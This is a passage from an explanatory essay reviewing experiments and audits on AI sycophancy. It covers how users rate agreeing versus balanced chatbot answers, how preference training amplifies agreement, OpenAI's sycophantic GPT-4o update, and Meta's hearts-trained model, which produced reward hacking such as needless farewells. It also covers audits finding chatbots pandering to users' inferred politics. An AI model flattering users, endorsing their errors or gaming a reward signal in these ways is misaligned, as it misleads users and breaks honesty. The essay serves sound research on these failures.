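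Each question got eight answers. Models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama families wrote five default answers with minimal instructions. GPT 5.4 wrote the other three: one arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a balanced one that gave each side a short paragraph and closed with a sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

Each of the 7,434 participants saw four issues. For each issue, they gave their own position and then read one answer, without knowing which model had written it or what instructions the model had been given. They rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

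The table shows average approval over the 20 issues.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude's default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini's default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok's default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama's default | 0.59 | 0.70 |

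Among both liberals and conservatives, approval of the balanced answer was 0.06 lower (about 8 percent) than approval of the answer that took their own side. Conservatives preferred the balanced answer to every model's default answer, while liberals slightly preferred the defaults from GPT, Claude and Llama. Replacing default answers with balanced ones would therefore please conservatives more than liberals.

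### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues use these ratings to define political neutrality. They first discard any answer if another one gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. The answers that remain form what economists call the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval:

neutral answer = the answer on the frontier that minimises |s₁ − s₂|

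Here s₁ and s₂ are the approval scores from the two sides. The researchers call this point maximum equal approval.

The averages in the table show why the definition needs both steps. Grok's default has the same 0.01 gap as the balanced answer, but both sides like the balanced answer better, so Grok's is not on the frontier. Claude's default stays on the frontier because no other answer does at least as well with both sides, but it loses to the balanced answer because its gap is 0.06. When the researchers applied the definition to each issue separately, the balanced answer won on 12 of the 20, and a default answer from Claude, Gemini or GPT won on the other eight.

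This definition doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what the centre is, and it works for issues that don't divide people into liberals and conservatives. But it makes neutrality depend on what people approve of, and both sides can approve of a bad answer. If research on rent control embarrassed both tenants' and landlords' groups, an answer that left it out might score higher with everyone. Stray and colleagues expect the need to satisfy opponents to encourage accuracy, but they leave factual disputes for later studies.

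The averages also hide issues on which balanced answers did worse with some groups. On abortion, the balanced answer lost 26 percent among conservatives, and on moving police funding to social services, it lost 14 percent among liberals. The researchers attribute these losses to people who object to any mention of the other side's case. One participant dismissed a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying, "There are not two sides of this coin".

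Balance affected ratings of fairness even less than it affected approval. When people saw the balanced answer instead of one that argued only their side, their agreement with "This AI response is fair" fell by 2 percent or less. That is good news for a company that wants to offer balanced answers. But because people considered an answer that argued only their side about as fair as a balanced one, an engineer who asked users to rate fairness would learn little about whether the answers were balanced.

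### From approval to choice

A loss of 8 percent matters more for a chatbot that can adapt to each user than for one that has to give everyone the same answer. If everyone gets the same answer and users are split evenly between liberals and conservatives, the balanced answer gets an average approval of about 0.69, compared with 0.61 for either one-sided answer. A one-sided answer does better only if more than about 78 percent of users are on its side. But a chatbot that can work out which side each user is on can get slightly more approval than the balanced answer by agreeing with everybody, with 0.74 from conservatives and 0.75 from liberals.

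Participants rated single answers rather than choosing between two assistants, so the size of the loss doesn't show how many would switch. An average gap of 0.06 could come from six people in a hundred who strongly approve of their own side's answer and strongly disapprove of the balanced one, while the other 94 are indifferent. If those 94 chose at random, the agreeing answer would win about 53 choices out of 100. The same gap could also come from all hundred people liking the agreeing answer slightly better, in which case they would all choose it.

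Westwood and colleagues (2025) showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers from 24 models to political questions and asked them to compare the answers' slant. Participants, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as leaning left. When the researchers instructed models to take a more neutral stance, people perceived less slant and, on average, said they were more interested in using the model. This is encouraging for balance, but it is a stated interest, which people may overstate for the same reasons they overstate their interest in impartial news. Stray and colleagues add that an answer can have no slant and still satisfy nobody, as when a chatbot refuses to discuss the subject.

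An experiment on news headlines comes closer to a real choice. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented Facebook posts. Each post carried a headline from Fox News, CBS News, MSNBC or "AI News", a fictitious outlet that supposedly worked without human involvement. The researchers randomly varied the source, author, headline slant, issue and number of likes, but used the same headlines for human and AI authors so that differences in writing couldn't explain the results. Half the participants picked the post they found more trustworthy in each pair, and the other half picked the one they would rather read.

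| Source of the post | Picked as more trustworthy | Picked to read |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded outlet | 64% | 58% |
| "AI News" | 41% | 45% |
| Opposing outlet | 40% | 42% |

Picking at random would give 50 percent. The researchers had expected people to prefer AI to an opposing outlet, since other studies suggest that people see machines as impartial. Instead, participants trusted the two about equally, and the small difference in what they wanted to read wasn't significant. This was true even of participants who generally trusted AI.

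Participants trusted neutral headlines about as much as headlines that favoured their own party, so the experiment gives little reason to think that people distrust neutral content. It does give good reason to think that an AI label doesn't make content seem neutral. Part of the distrust of the AI source may have been distrust of an unfamiliar outlet with no editors. People who ask a chatbot about rent control may also not share that distrust, since they have already chosen to hear from an AI.

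### Advice about personal conflicts

People ask chatbots about personal conflicts as well as politics. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to find out what people thought of such answers.

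In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum. Other Reddit users had judged that person in the wrong, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read an AI reply that either approved of the person's behaviour or sided with the Reddit users. In the third experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

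In all three experiments, participants rated the approving replies higher. In the live chats, the approving chatbot scored 0.46 points higher for quality on a seven-point scale, and 0.61 points higher for how likely participants said they were to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted it more. The chats also changed how people saw the conflict. Those who had talked to the approving chatbot were about one point more convinced that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the experiments with imagined conflicts, participants wrote a message to the other person, and 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read an approving one.

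Participants gave their ratings straight after the conversation, so the ratings reflect what they wanted at that moment. We don't know whether they would have given the same ratings later. Ana, for example, might rate an approving answer highly but wish a week later that she had apologised to her sister.

The critical chatbot was also an unusually harsh alternative. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed it to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". That matched the Reddit users' verdict on the imagined conflicts. But nobody had judged the real conflicts that participants recalled, and the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous ones. Some participants were probably in the right, and for them the approving chatbot was more accurate.

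The experiments therefore show that people prefer approval to disapproval, but not that they prefer it to a fair hearing of both sides, because no chatbot offered one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the missing neutral condition and explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. For example, if Ana describes her side of a quarrel and a chatbot suggests next steps without questioning her account, she may conclude that it agrees with her.

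### Adding an ordinary chatbot

Naveed and Fain compared four versions of a chatbot based on GPT-5.4-mini, including an ordinary one with no special instructions. An "objective" version had instructions to stay respectful but put accuracy before agreement, and to hold its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it. A third version was mildly sycophantic and the fourth strongly so. Two hundred Americans each used one version to discuss three topics, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard.

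Participants gave the objective version the lowest ratings. Its average satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and participants also found it less respectful and less trustworthy. But the two sycophantic versions did no better than the ordinary version on any of these measures. With about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed small differences.

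The ordinary version was already quite agreeable. In a separate test on questions about the user's field, it sided with the user's stated view 72 percent of the time, whereas an even-handed chatbot would do so about half the time. In another test, a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the correct answer 82 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the ordinary version and 9 percent for the strongly sycophantic one. The strongly sycophantic version was therefore much less accurate than the ordinary one, and participants didn't detectably prefer it. However, the test was separate from the participants' discussions, so they never saw most of those errors and couldn't mark the chatbot down for them.

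Hall and Hart (2026) found a similar pattern in an experiment that Lee (2026) describes in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. They had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with a validating chatbot, a challenging one or a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer replies. The default model had similar effects to the validating chatbot.

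In both experiments, a chatbot designed to agree did little better than an ordinary one. There is therefore better evidence that people like agreement than that they want ever more of it.

### Agreement that looks like fairness

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political conversations with chatbots, involving 3,285 Americans. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, participants discussed gun control with a version of GPT-4o that validated their views, one that questioned them, or one without special instructions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

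Participants preferred chatbots that validated their opinions to ones that challenged them, and chose to interact with the validating ones. They saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, although the researchers had instructed both kinds to take a stance on the user's opinion. This resembles the hostile media effect, in which partisans see neutral coverage as slanted against them, except that here people missed a slant in their own favour.

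The conversations changed people's opinions a little. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the control group and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the challenging chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. A chatbot without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity. It seems an ordinary chatbot can be agreeable enough to get good ratings without hardening people's views as much as one designed to validate them.

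To separate the effects of facts and validation, the third experiment had some chatbots supply facts on one side of the issue and others only validate or disagree. The one-sided facts accounted for the effect on how extreme and certain people's views were, whereas validation accounted for their enjoyment. This suggests that a chatbot could acknowledge why high rents worry Ana, which she would enjoy, and then give her the evidence on both sides. The experiment didn't test that combination, and she might enjoy the acknowledgment less if the landlords' case followed it.

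Cheng and colleagues also found that people struggle to notice when a chatbot is agreeing with them. Their participants often called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that they called both kinds of chatbot objective at the same rate. One reason may be that the models rarely told users outright that they were right, but approved in measured, academic language. When a user admitted pretending to be unemployed for two years to test a girlfriend, one model called this "unconventional" and credited the user with a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

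People who do notice sycophancy may react differently. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who found its feedback meaningless once they realised it would validate any position, and others who valued the support.

### Rating before and after learning the truth

If Ana gives five stars to an answer that agrees with her, she may enjoy the agreement or may believe the answer is correct. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment that separates these motives by varying when people learn the truth.

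The plan is for 800 American adults to answer 40 multiple-choice questions. Half get questions on English and mathematics, and half get questions about American demographic groups that people often misjudge. On 30 of the questions, they give their own answer, see an AI's answer, state how likely the AI's answer is to be correct, and rate it from zero to five stars. Some learn the correct answer before they rate the AI's, and others only afterwards.

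Suppose Ana is asked what share of Americans belong to some group. She answers 30 percent, the AI agrees, and the truth is 10 percent. If she rates the AI before learning the truth, she may rate it highly because she thinks it is right. To rule out that reason, researchers can tell her the truth first and then have her rate two wrong answers, one that repeats her mistake and one that makes a different mistake. If she rates the one that repeats her mistake higher, she values agreement for its own sake, or at least forgives an error that she made too.

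The experiment also varies how often the AI agrees with people while keeping its accuracy nearly constant. When a participant is right, the AI agrees 75 percent of the time. When the participant is wrong, it does one of the following:

| Group | Repeats the participant's error | Gives the correct answer | Gives a different wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 45% | 44% | 11% |
| Low agreement | 25% | 47% | 28% |

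For someone who gets 60 percent of the questions right, the AI would agree 63 percent of the time in the first group and 55 percent in the second. Its accuracy would be nearly the same in both groups, at about 63 and 64 percent, so a difference between them would reflect agreement rather than accuracy.

The researchers tell participants how their ratings affect the AI's answers, which gives them a reason to reward the kind of answer they want. They also plan to measure how much people would pay for an AI that fits their ratings. If someone gave five stars to flattery but wouldn't pay for a flattering assistant, their two revealed preferences would differ. According to the registration, raters who label answers for AI companies usually aren't told the truth, so the ratings participants give before learning it are the ones that resemble training data.

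### Why the results differ

Stray and colleagues conclude that balance reduces approval only slightly, while Cheng and colleagues conclude that people prefer sycophantic AI. Their results are closer than these conclusions suggest. The table below gives each gap in ratings as a percentage of the distance between the lowest and highest possible ratings.

| Study | Higher-rated option | Alternative | Rating | Gap |
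|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | Own side's answer | Balanced answer | Approval | 6 |
| Stray and colleagues | Own side's answer | Other side's answer | Approval | 27 |
| Cheng and colleagues, real conflicts | Approving chatbot | Disapproving chatbot | Quality | 8 |
| Cheng and colleagues, imagined conflicts | Approving reply | Disapproving reply | Quality | 11 and 15 |
| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary chatbot | Objective chatbot | Satisfaction | 16 |

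Because the questions and scales differ, only large differences in the last column mean much. The preference for an approving chatbot in real conflicts (8) is only slightly larger than the preference for one's own side over a balanced answer (6), which Stray and colleagues call relatively small. In their study, the gap is more than four times as large when the other side's answer replaces the balanced one. A researcher who offered only the two one-sided answers would conclude that people insist on agreement, much as a study that offers only like-minded and opposing news can understate people's interest in neutral articles.

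Studies also use "sycophancy" to mean different things. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in a conflict, supporting their politics and failing to question how they describe a situation. A balanced political answer avoids supporting users' politics without telling them they are wrong. The objective chatbot in Naveed and Fain's experiment judged each participant's arguments and pointed out flaws, which may be why it lost more approval than the balanced answer.

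The subject probably matters too. People disliked a political answer from the other side more than they disliked criticism of their own conduct. They may suspect an opposing political answer of bias, while someone describing an ambiguous quarrel half expects to hear that they were partly at fault. This comparison is only suggestive, because the studies asked about approval in one case and quality in the other.

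In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants' preference for answers that agreed with them was no stronger for their own real conflicts than for imagined ones. However, they received a single verdict on an imagined conflict but discussed a real one in an eight-turn chat, which gave them room to explain themselves and perhaps soften the criticism.

Tone may account for part of every gap. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings separated into three components. Raters tended to think well of chatbots that seemed excited to talk and badly of ones that seemed obsequious, for example by flattering the user too much. The results for uncritical agreement were mixed. The raters were judging a stranger's conversation, so they had less to gain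 from the flattery than the user did. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people minded that the objective chatbot disagreed or how it disagreed.

Finally, most of these studies measured ratings rather than choices. Rathje and colleagues let people choose, but only between a chatbot that validated them and one that challenged them. None of these experiments offered people both a balanced assistant and an agreeing one and recorded which they went back to.

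## What does a reward model learn from clicks, thumbs and ratings?

In most of the experiments on AI answers, people rated the answers right after reading them. Users who tap a thumbs-up and paid raters who pick the better answer usually do the same. What a reward model learns from these labels depends on what people were responding to when they gave them.

Suppose each answer has a considered value, c, which is how well it satisfies a person's considered want, and a momentary appeal, m, which is how well it satisfies their momentary want. The person's choices follow a mixture of the two:

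u = (1 − w)c + wm

The weight w is 0 for someone who judges an answer only by its considered value and 1 for someone who responds only to its momentary appeal.

Ana asks a chatbot about rent control, and it writes two answers. The balanced one has a considered value of 1.0 and a momentary appeal of 0, while the one that agrees with her has a considered value of 0.4 and a momentary appeal of 1.0. If momentary appeal has weight w and considered value has weight 1 − w, the balanced answer is worth 1 − w and the agreeing one is worth 0.4 + 0.6w. They tie when w is 0.375. The table uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn these values into choice probabilities.

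| w | Balanced answer (u) | Agreeing answer (u) | Comparisons the agreeing answer wins | Higher-scoring answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 35% | Balanced |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 45% | Balanced |
| 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 50% | Tie |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 55% | Agreeing |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 73% | Agreeing |

Raising w from 0.25 to 0.5 changes only ten choices in a hundred, but a chatbot that picks the highest-scoring answer every time goes from always giving the balanced answer to never giving it. The balanced answer still wins 45 percent of comparisons at w = 0.5.

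### Why more data doesn't remove the bias

The logarithm of the ratio of wins sets the gap between two fitted scores. If people's choices follow u, this logarithm equals the gap in u, so the scores equal u plus a constant that doesn't affect any prediction.

More comparisons only make the estimate of u more precise. At w = 0.5, the agreeing answer's true lead in u is 0.2. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is also about 0.2, so the developer can hardly tell which answer is ahead. With 10,000, the standard error falls to 0.02, and the developer can be confident that the agreeing answer should score higher, even though it is 0.6 behind in considered value.

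Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse the general case in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They find that with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, the scores reproduce the raters' preferences, including any bias towards agreeing with the user.

Some rating errors average out. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that the effect of raters' moods shrinks as labels accumulate if the moods are independent and push in no particular direction. If stressful working conditions push many raters the same way for months, the effect stays in the data. They haven't measured this. If most people enjoy agreement, the momentary appeal of an answer that agrees with them would also push ratings in one direction, and collecting more labels wouldn't remove it.

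A developer also can't infer w from the scores. If the balanced answer scores 0.5 and the agreeing one 0.7, the developer can't rule out that w is 0 and that people, on reflection, value the agreeing answer more. This is Kleinberg and Mullainathan's inversion problem again, and collecting more comparisons of this kind doesn't solve it.

### How training magnifies a small lead

A trained chatbot won't always pick the top-scoring answer, because training penalises it for drifting from its starting point. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(β × gap in scores), where β measures how strongly the developer optimises for reward.

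Suppose the starting model gives the agreeing answer 20 percent of the time and the gap is 0.2. The share rises to 23 percent with β = 1, 65 percent with β = 10, and 93 percent with β = 20.

Another method, best-of-N, has the model write N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a lead of 0.001 has the same effect as a lead of 0.2. With N = 4, the agreeing answer's share rises from 20 to 59 percent, the chance that at least one of the four answers agrees. With N = 16, it rises to 97 percent.

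The same procedure can also nearly eliminate sycophancy. At w = 0.25, the balanced answer scores higher, and the chatbot agrees with Ana only if all four of its attempts do, which happens 0.2 percent of the time. Optimisation strengthens whichever tendency the reward favours, as long as the starting model sometimes shows it.

### What the derivation assumes

The formula assumes that Ana has a stable considered value for each answer, which Infante and colleagues would question. It also adds c and m on a common scale and gives everyone the same w, though w probably varies between people, between subjects, and with how rushed a person is.

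Raters also differ in which answers please them. Suppose a liberal answer has a considered value of 0.4 for everyone but appeals only to liberals. At w = 0.5, it beats the balanced answer 55 percent of the time among liberals and 43 percent among conservatives. In an evenly split group, it wins 49 percent of the time, slightly less often than the balanced answer.

That protection disappears if the reward model can infer the user's views. It can learn to score liberal answers higher for liberals and conservative answers higher for conservatives. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn a general rule in favour of agreement even when its data cover both sides of an issue. They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, because they are more likely to share the mistakes in those questions. Thumbs-up buttons collect ratings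 from the people who asked the questions, whereas paid raters often judge answers to someone else's question.

When there are many possible answers, the reward model's scores also depend on how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 55 percent of comparisons with each of nine corrections but only 5 percent with a tenth, excellent one. The average of the ten log-odds is about −0.11, so the reward model scores the agreeing answer below the average correction, even though most raters prefer it to nine of the ten.

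Shapira and colleagues tested several public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a mistaken belief, such as a user suggesting the wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average.

The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which picks the answer the reward model scores highest. Sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The reward models favoured the truth more often than not, so preference training does not always reward flattery. But these questions had right answers. Raters have fewer facts to help them resist an agreeable answer when the question is whether a city should adopt rent control.

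### ChatGPT's thumbs-up signal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on April 25, 2025. Among other changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

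Adding a thumbs reward can make the combined reward favor an agreeing answer over a balanced one, even if nobody intends it. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary reward scores the balanced answer 0.3 higher and the thumbs reward scores the agreeing answer 0.6 higher. If the developer adds the thumbs reward with a weight of 0.4, the balanced answer still leads by 0.06, but with a weight of 0.6, the agreeing answer leads by 0.06.

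OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different users, the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company went ahead with the release because of the positive signals from users.

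The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which can reflect momentary appeal. If the thumbs reward had taught the model to please people in the moment, that would also have helped it pass the test. To reveal a bias in the training signal, a test has to measure something that doesn't share the bias.

By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since committed to blocking releases over qualitative concerns even when A/B tests look good.

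OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, and the company published neither the weights of its rewards nor the test results. The thumbs signal therefore probably contributed to the sycophancy, but outsiders can't tell how much.

### Hearts and farewells

Han and colleagues at Meta published much more detail about their reward model, which was trained on the hearts that users add to messages. They found that it gave high scores to warm, encouraging messages, and often to farewells. It was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones. It also sometimes penalised justified refusals, since people seldom add a heart to a refusal.

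The reward model predicted hearts very well. Its scores for ten versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live use. Evidently, a model can predict people's reactions accurately even when it has little information about whether an answer is true.

The researchers then tested their three weights for the hearts on real users, with at least a million prompts for each version.

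| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from the annotator-based reward model. Hearts are rare, so a 28 percent rise means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 9.7 percent gain is less certain, with a 95 percent interval of about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. The largest gains came in emotional conversations, such as role-play and relationship support.

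Both chatbots trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and it repeatedly told one user who typed gibberish to take care. The researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising the score in a way that doesn't serve the developer's purpose.

The farewells point to a problem that the formula leaves out, which is that a reward model could credit the wrong message even if every heart came from careful thought (w = 0). In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. People often added a heart as they ended a conversation, so many were probably reacting to the help they had already received. The reward model could learn only that farewells and hearts went together. Clicks by D'Ignazi and colleagues' news readers present a similar problem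 because they partly reflect where an article appeared.

Hearts carry some useful information. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of still being active in the second week, after the researchers adjusted for how much people had used the chatbot that day. But returning is also a form of engagement, and someone may return because the chatbot helped them or because it flatters them.

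### Ratings before and after people act

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude for what they call disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's theory that neighbours are spying on them, or write a breakup message that the user sends unchanged.

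Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs some of the researchers, reports that severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, and severe potential for misaligned actions in about 1 in 6,000. Sycophantic validation was the most common route to false beliefs.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

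The pattern changed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have adopted value judgments that weren't their own or acted against their values. Some regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted. But approval stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and, in some cases, acted on them.

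This comparison of momentary and considered wants is less direct than it looks. The researchers often recognised the first two kinds of harm because users expressed regret, so the low ratings in those cases partly reflect how the researchers selected them. People who acted on Claude's advice and were pleased with the result would be harder to find. The ratings also came from different conversations, so they don't show the same people changing their minds.

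The result for false beliefs suggests that waiting before asking for a rating isn't always enough to get a considered judgment, which requires the user to be informed. If Ana sends a harsh message and her sister stops speaking to her, she has a reason to revise her opinion of the advice. But if a chatbot persuades her that landlords secretly control the city council, a month may pass without her learning that it's false, and she may be just as grateful as before.

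The evidence is also limited because people who press the buttons may not be typical users and each rating covers a whole conversation. The researchers don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Users may have given Claude a thumbs-up because it was warm or thorough in conversations that also happened to be risky.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw disempowering replies from a chatbot, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. Picking from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones. So, at least on these artificial prompts, the reward model didn't favour disempowering replies as users' thumbs ratings did, but it didn't penalise them much either.

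### Mouse movements and gaze

Few users press a feedback button, so researchers have looked for signals that people give off without trying. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) paid 59 online workers to ask chatbots 1,336 questions about topics such as people and events on Wikipedia. A website recorded each worker's mouse position about ten times a second and used a webcam to estimate where they were looking.

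For 695 of the questions, workers saw two answers side by side and chose one. A reward model that read only the text predicted their choice 55 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. One that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64 percent. The mouse data helped more than the gaze data, especially for long answers, where workers had to move the mouse to scroll. Workers tended to spend more time on the answer they preferred and to read further into it.

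The researchers then used the predicted choices to train eight small language models, and had another AI model score the results from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone improved the average score by 0.12 points. Adding mouse data raised the improvement to 0.35, but adding gaze as well lowered it to 0.19, although gaze had made the predictions slightly more accurate. Webcam estimates of gaze are noisy, and the researchers suspect that their reward model had fitted some of the noise.

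Chang and colleagues found a better way to predict u. They trained their reward model to match the choice each worker made on the spot, so the target still includes whatever momentary appeal influenced that choice. A developer who used reading time as the reward instead of the workers' choices might do worse, since people also linger over sentences that confuse or annoy them.

The method also cannot score an answer until a person has read it. Mouse tracking would let a company infer what users like without asking them, a privacy risk the researchers acknowledge.

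### Chatbots that adapt to a user's politics

If a reward model learns to favour agreement with each user, a chatbot trained with it should give liberals and conservatives different answers. Several audits in 2026 found chatbots doing this.

In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans in the US disagree. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 percent of the questions. That share fell to between 14 and 43 percent when the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85 and 93 percent when the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

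The smaller shift to the left may partly reflect what the models assumed about an unidentified user. When the researchers gave no hint about the user's politics and asked which answer the user wanted to hear, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75 percent of the time. The audit also made the models choose from fixed options, so they couldn't offer the case for each side.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations between scripted users and six assistants that could answer in free text. The users revealed their views through small talk, then asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On a scale from 0 (abortion should always be illegal) to 10 (always legal), GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.40 for strong liberals and 4.82 for strong conservatives. Gemma never took a position. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its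 replies to strong conservatives and 3 percent of its replies to everyone else.

Timoneda counts a reply as a refusal if it sets out both sides without endorsing either. Someone who wants a verdict would agree, but that reply might be the balanced answer Ana asked for. An assistant with a high refusal rate in this audit may therefore be more balanced than one with a low rate.

*AI Pandering* (2026) reports an audit of ChatGPT and Grok in which simulated users implied their ideology without stating it while discussing immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations and recommended different news sources to different users. A person who asks such a chatbot where to read both sides may get a list that favours their side.

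These audits measure what chatbots do, and preference training is only one possible cause. Törnberg and Schimmel consider it plausible. Another possible cause is that models interpret "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request for a conservative view. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that this can't be the whole explanation, since the models predicted that users would want particular answers even without such a statement, but accept that it probably plays a part.

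Other results suggest more than one cause. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 450 political dilemmas, sometimes giving the model a description of the user's political group and sometimes an opinion from the user. How far a model shifted in response to one didn't predict how far it shifted in response to the other. If a single learned tendency to agree caused both shifts, they would probably be more closely correlated.

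How much an assistant agrees with users also depends on the subject. In Timoneda's audit, all six assistants moved towards the user's opinion on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but five of the six kept their positions on climate change and Nazism. Developers' rules, standing instructions and filters can therefore hide a tendency to agree, or create differences that raters didn't cause. Timoneda notes that outsiders usually can't tell which step produced a given behaviour.

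Shapira and colleagues compared a model before and after preference training and found that it endorsed users' mistakes more often afterward. This is evidence that preference training makes models more likely to agree with users' factual errors. The political audits tested only finished models, so they can't show whether preference training taught those models to take their users' side.

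## How can feedback be collected so that it reflects considered wants?

Ana could give a more considered rating if she waited until she knew how a chatbot's advice had turned out. If she rates shopping advice straight away, she has to guess whether the television she just bought will suit her, and the chatbot's own claims influence that guess. A chatbot trained on such ratings can score well by raising her hopes.

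### Asking after the consequences are known

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a way to remove this incentive without waiting for real purchases. A simulated customer acts on the chatbot's advice, and a language model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the 8K resolution the customer wanted. An evaluator rates the advice only after this simulation. The language model simulates the outcome without using the chatbot's claims, so exaggerating doesn't improve the outcome.

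In the main experiment, the customer has one requirement and chooses among three products whose features only the chatbot can see. The researchers score a purchase at −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement, and score buying nothing at 0. If the product does meet it, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If Ana needs 8K and the suitable televisions cost $1,200 and $1,500, she scores 1 for buying the first, 0.8 for the second and −1 for a cheaper one without 8K.

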